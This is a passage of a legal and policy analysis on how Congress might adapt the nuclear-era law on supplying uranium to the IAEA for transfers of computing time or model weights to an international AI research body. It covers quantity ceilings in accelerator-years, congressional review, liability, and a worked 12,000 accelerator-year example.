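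| Instructions to the US representative | Section 4, Participation Act | None |
| Protection of secrets | Section 144; the Statute's confidentiality rule | Cover for trade secrets and users' data |
| Safeguards | Section 123; Article XII of the Statute | Records of jobs; a rule for newly trained models |
| Liability | Article III, 1959 agreement | Someone whom injured outsiders can sue |
| Duration | 1959 agreement | A few years at a time |
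| Change of the body's charter | Section 8, Participation Act | An end to the supply power as well |

Section 55 is a better model for acquiring AI assets than section 52, under which the government owned all enriched uranium. Section 55 now lets the government buy or requisition special nuclear material "or any interest therein", and pay in advance. An interest can be less than ownership, such as the right to use a machine for a year. An AI Act could copy the power to buy and leave out requisition, because companies already sell computing time. The Act would also need to provide money for the purchases.

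Since 1974, section 54 has also let the government license private suppliers to send nuclear material abroad. They must meet the same conditions as the government, except on price. A similar clause would let a cloud company supply computing time directly to an AI body, without the government buying it first. The AI law should specify whether such supplies count towards the limit.

Because the body could pass its assets on, legislators would want to know which members, contractors and researchers could use anything it received, as well as the name of the recipient. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed.

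In 1957, the US Congress required that American participation in the IAEA further both the agency's aims and the national policy in the Atomic Energy Act. AI has no comparable act, so a transfer law would itself have to specify how the transferred assets could be used. It might allow safety testing, medical research and running approved models, and ban weapons work and any training run above a set size.

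The quantity limit needs a unit, such as the accelerator-year, which is one AI chip running for a year, or 8,760 chip-hours. A new chip does far more work in a year than an old one, so the transfer law should name a reference chip and set rates for converting other chips to it. The FRONTIER bill, which Congress received in July, would let officials raise its computing threshold by regulation, with a review at least every two years. The transfer law could let officials update the conversion rates in a similar way while Congress kept control of the total quantity.

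The US pledge to match other members' contributions needs tighter wording than in 1957. It should count only computing time that the body can actually use. Otherwise, a member could increase the American contribution by pledging machines it was about to switch off.

The Act could keep the president's written finding and the 30-day wait for congressional review. Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to block a transfer. Congress should review the main agreement rather than each computing job, since computing time goes to waste while officials deliberate. A deadline like the State Department's 60 days would help with smaller decisions, though it should probably be shorter.

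AI has no category like Restricted Data, so an AI Act would have to rely on trade-secret law, contracts and ordinary classification. The July FRONTIER text has a useful rule for published audit reports. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details, but must describe what it removed and why.

Liability is harder to settle than it was for uranium, because a model running for the body could damage a company in a country that never joined it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. If a transfer agreement shifted that liability to the body, the victim might have nobody to sue, because international organisations often have immunity in national courts. The Act could require the body to carry insurance or waive its immunity for such claims.

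The last two clauses are simple to adapt. A renewable term of three or four years would match the useful life of the chips. If the Senate rejects a change to the body's charter, the power to supply AI assets should end too. The 1957 Act did not provide for this.

### A worked example: 12,000 accelerator-years

In a hypothetical example, Congress authorises the Energy Department to supply an international AI research body with 10,000 accelerator-years of computing time over four years, plus an amount equal to what other members contribute. The other members pledge 2,000 accelerator-years and make the time available. The American ceiling then rises to 12,000, and the body can draw on up to 14,000 in all.

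A cloud company owns the machines, which stay in the United States. The department buys the right to use them and passes it on to the body. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the full American share would cost about $210 million. The old $50,000 limit on gifts would cover fewer than three chip-years at that price, so Congress would have to set a much higher limit if it wanted poor countries to use the time for free.

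The body's board chooses the projects. The American representative votes as the president instructs but has only one vote. The department can refuse a job only if the job falls outside the permitted purposes or breaks the security rules, and the department must give its reasons. This gives the supplier more say than the IAEA Statute gave suppliers of uranium.

The board then approves a hospital network's request to train a model that reads X-rays. The project needs 1,200 chips for six months, or 600 accelerator-years. After three months, the operator's records show that the users are training something else.

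| Event | Change | Left under the US ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Congress authorises the fixed amount | +10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other members contribute | +2,000 | 12,000 |
| The board approves the X-ray project | −600 | 11,400 |
| The operator stops the project halfway | +300 | 11,700 |

The operator can stop the job immediately without help from anyone abroad. The partly trained model stays on the American machines because the Act lets users remove weights only after the body has approved them. The unused 300 accelerator-years become available again under the ceiling, but the department may still have to pay for idle chips during the dispute.

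Supply could also end without any violation if Congress refused the next year's funding or the Senate rejected a change to the body's charter. The Act might then give approved projects 90 days to finish, much as the Participation Act let officials settle existing commitments.

### The same Act with model weights

Suppose Congress authorises ten copies of one leading model's weights, plus one copy for each model that other members contribute. If they contribute two models, the ceiling is 12 copies. This ceiling stops working at the first delivery, because the recipient can then make as many copies as it likes. Matching contributions one for one also fails, because two small models may be worth far less than two copies of the leading one, and there is no agreed unit for comparing them.

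Other clauses would work only in part. The Act can set a price for the first copy but cannot make later users pay it. When the term ends or the Senate rejects a new charter, the body loses its legal right to use the weights but may still have them. Safeguards can cover the machines inspectors know about but would miss a copy running elsewhere. The government would also need the developer's permission to transfer the model.

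The clauses about decisions made in Washington would still work for AI transfers. Congress could name the recipient, require a finding, review the agreement and have the president instruct the American representative. But most of this control would have to be exercised before the transfer. A better Act for model weights would have Congress approve each model by name, after the president found that the risk would be acceptable even if everyone obtained the weights. Under the July FRONTIER text, releasing a model's weights can already count as a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and that assessment could support the president's finding.

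### Copying the nuclear Acts or starting again

One reason to copy the nuclear law is that most of its clauses deal with problems that have little to do with uranium. In 1957 Congress did not know how the new IAEA would behave, so it limited what the executive branch could supply and gave itself time to object. A Congress unsure about an AI body could do the same with computing time. Private ownership of AI assets is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Congress adapted the nuclear law to private ownership in 1964 and 1974.

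The case for starting again is that section 54 depended on the laws around it. It was an exception to a ban, and nobody but the government could export enriched uranium, so a limit on what the government supplied also limited what the agency could get from the United States. AI companies already sell computing time to foreign customers unless export rules prevent it. If Congress capped the government's supply at 12,000 accelerator-years, the cap would limit public spending, but the body could still buy another 50,000 from a cloud company.

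The second argument is stronger on authority, because the nuclear Acts do not authorize anyone to transfer a chip or a model. It also means Congress could not just replace "uranium" with "computing time" in section 54. To control the total amount transferred, Congress would have to count private sales as well, through export licences or a rule like the one for private nuclear suppliers. Drafters could reuse the clauses on findings, review and voting with few changes, because those clauses do not depend on a government monopoly.
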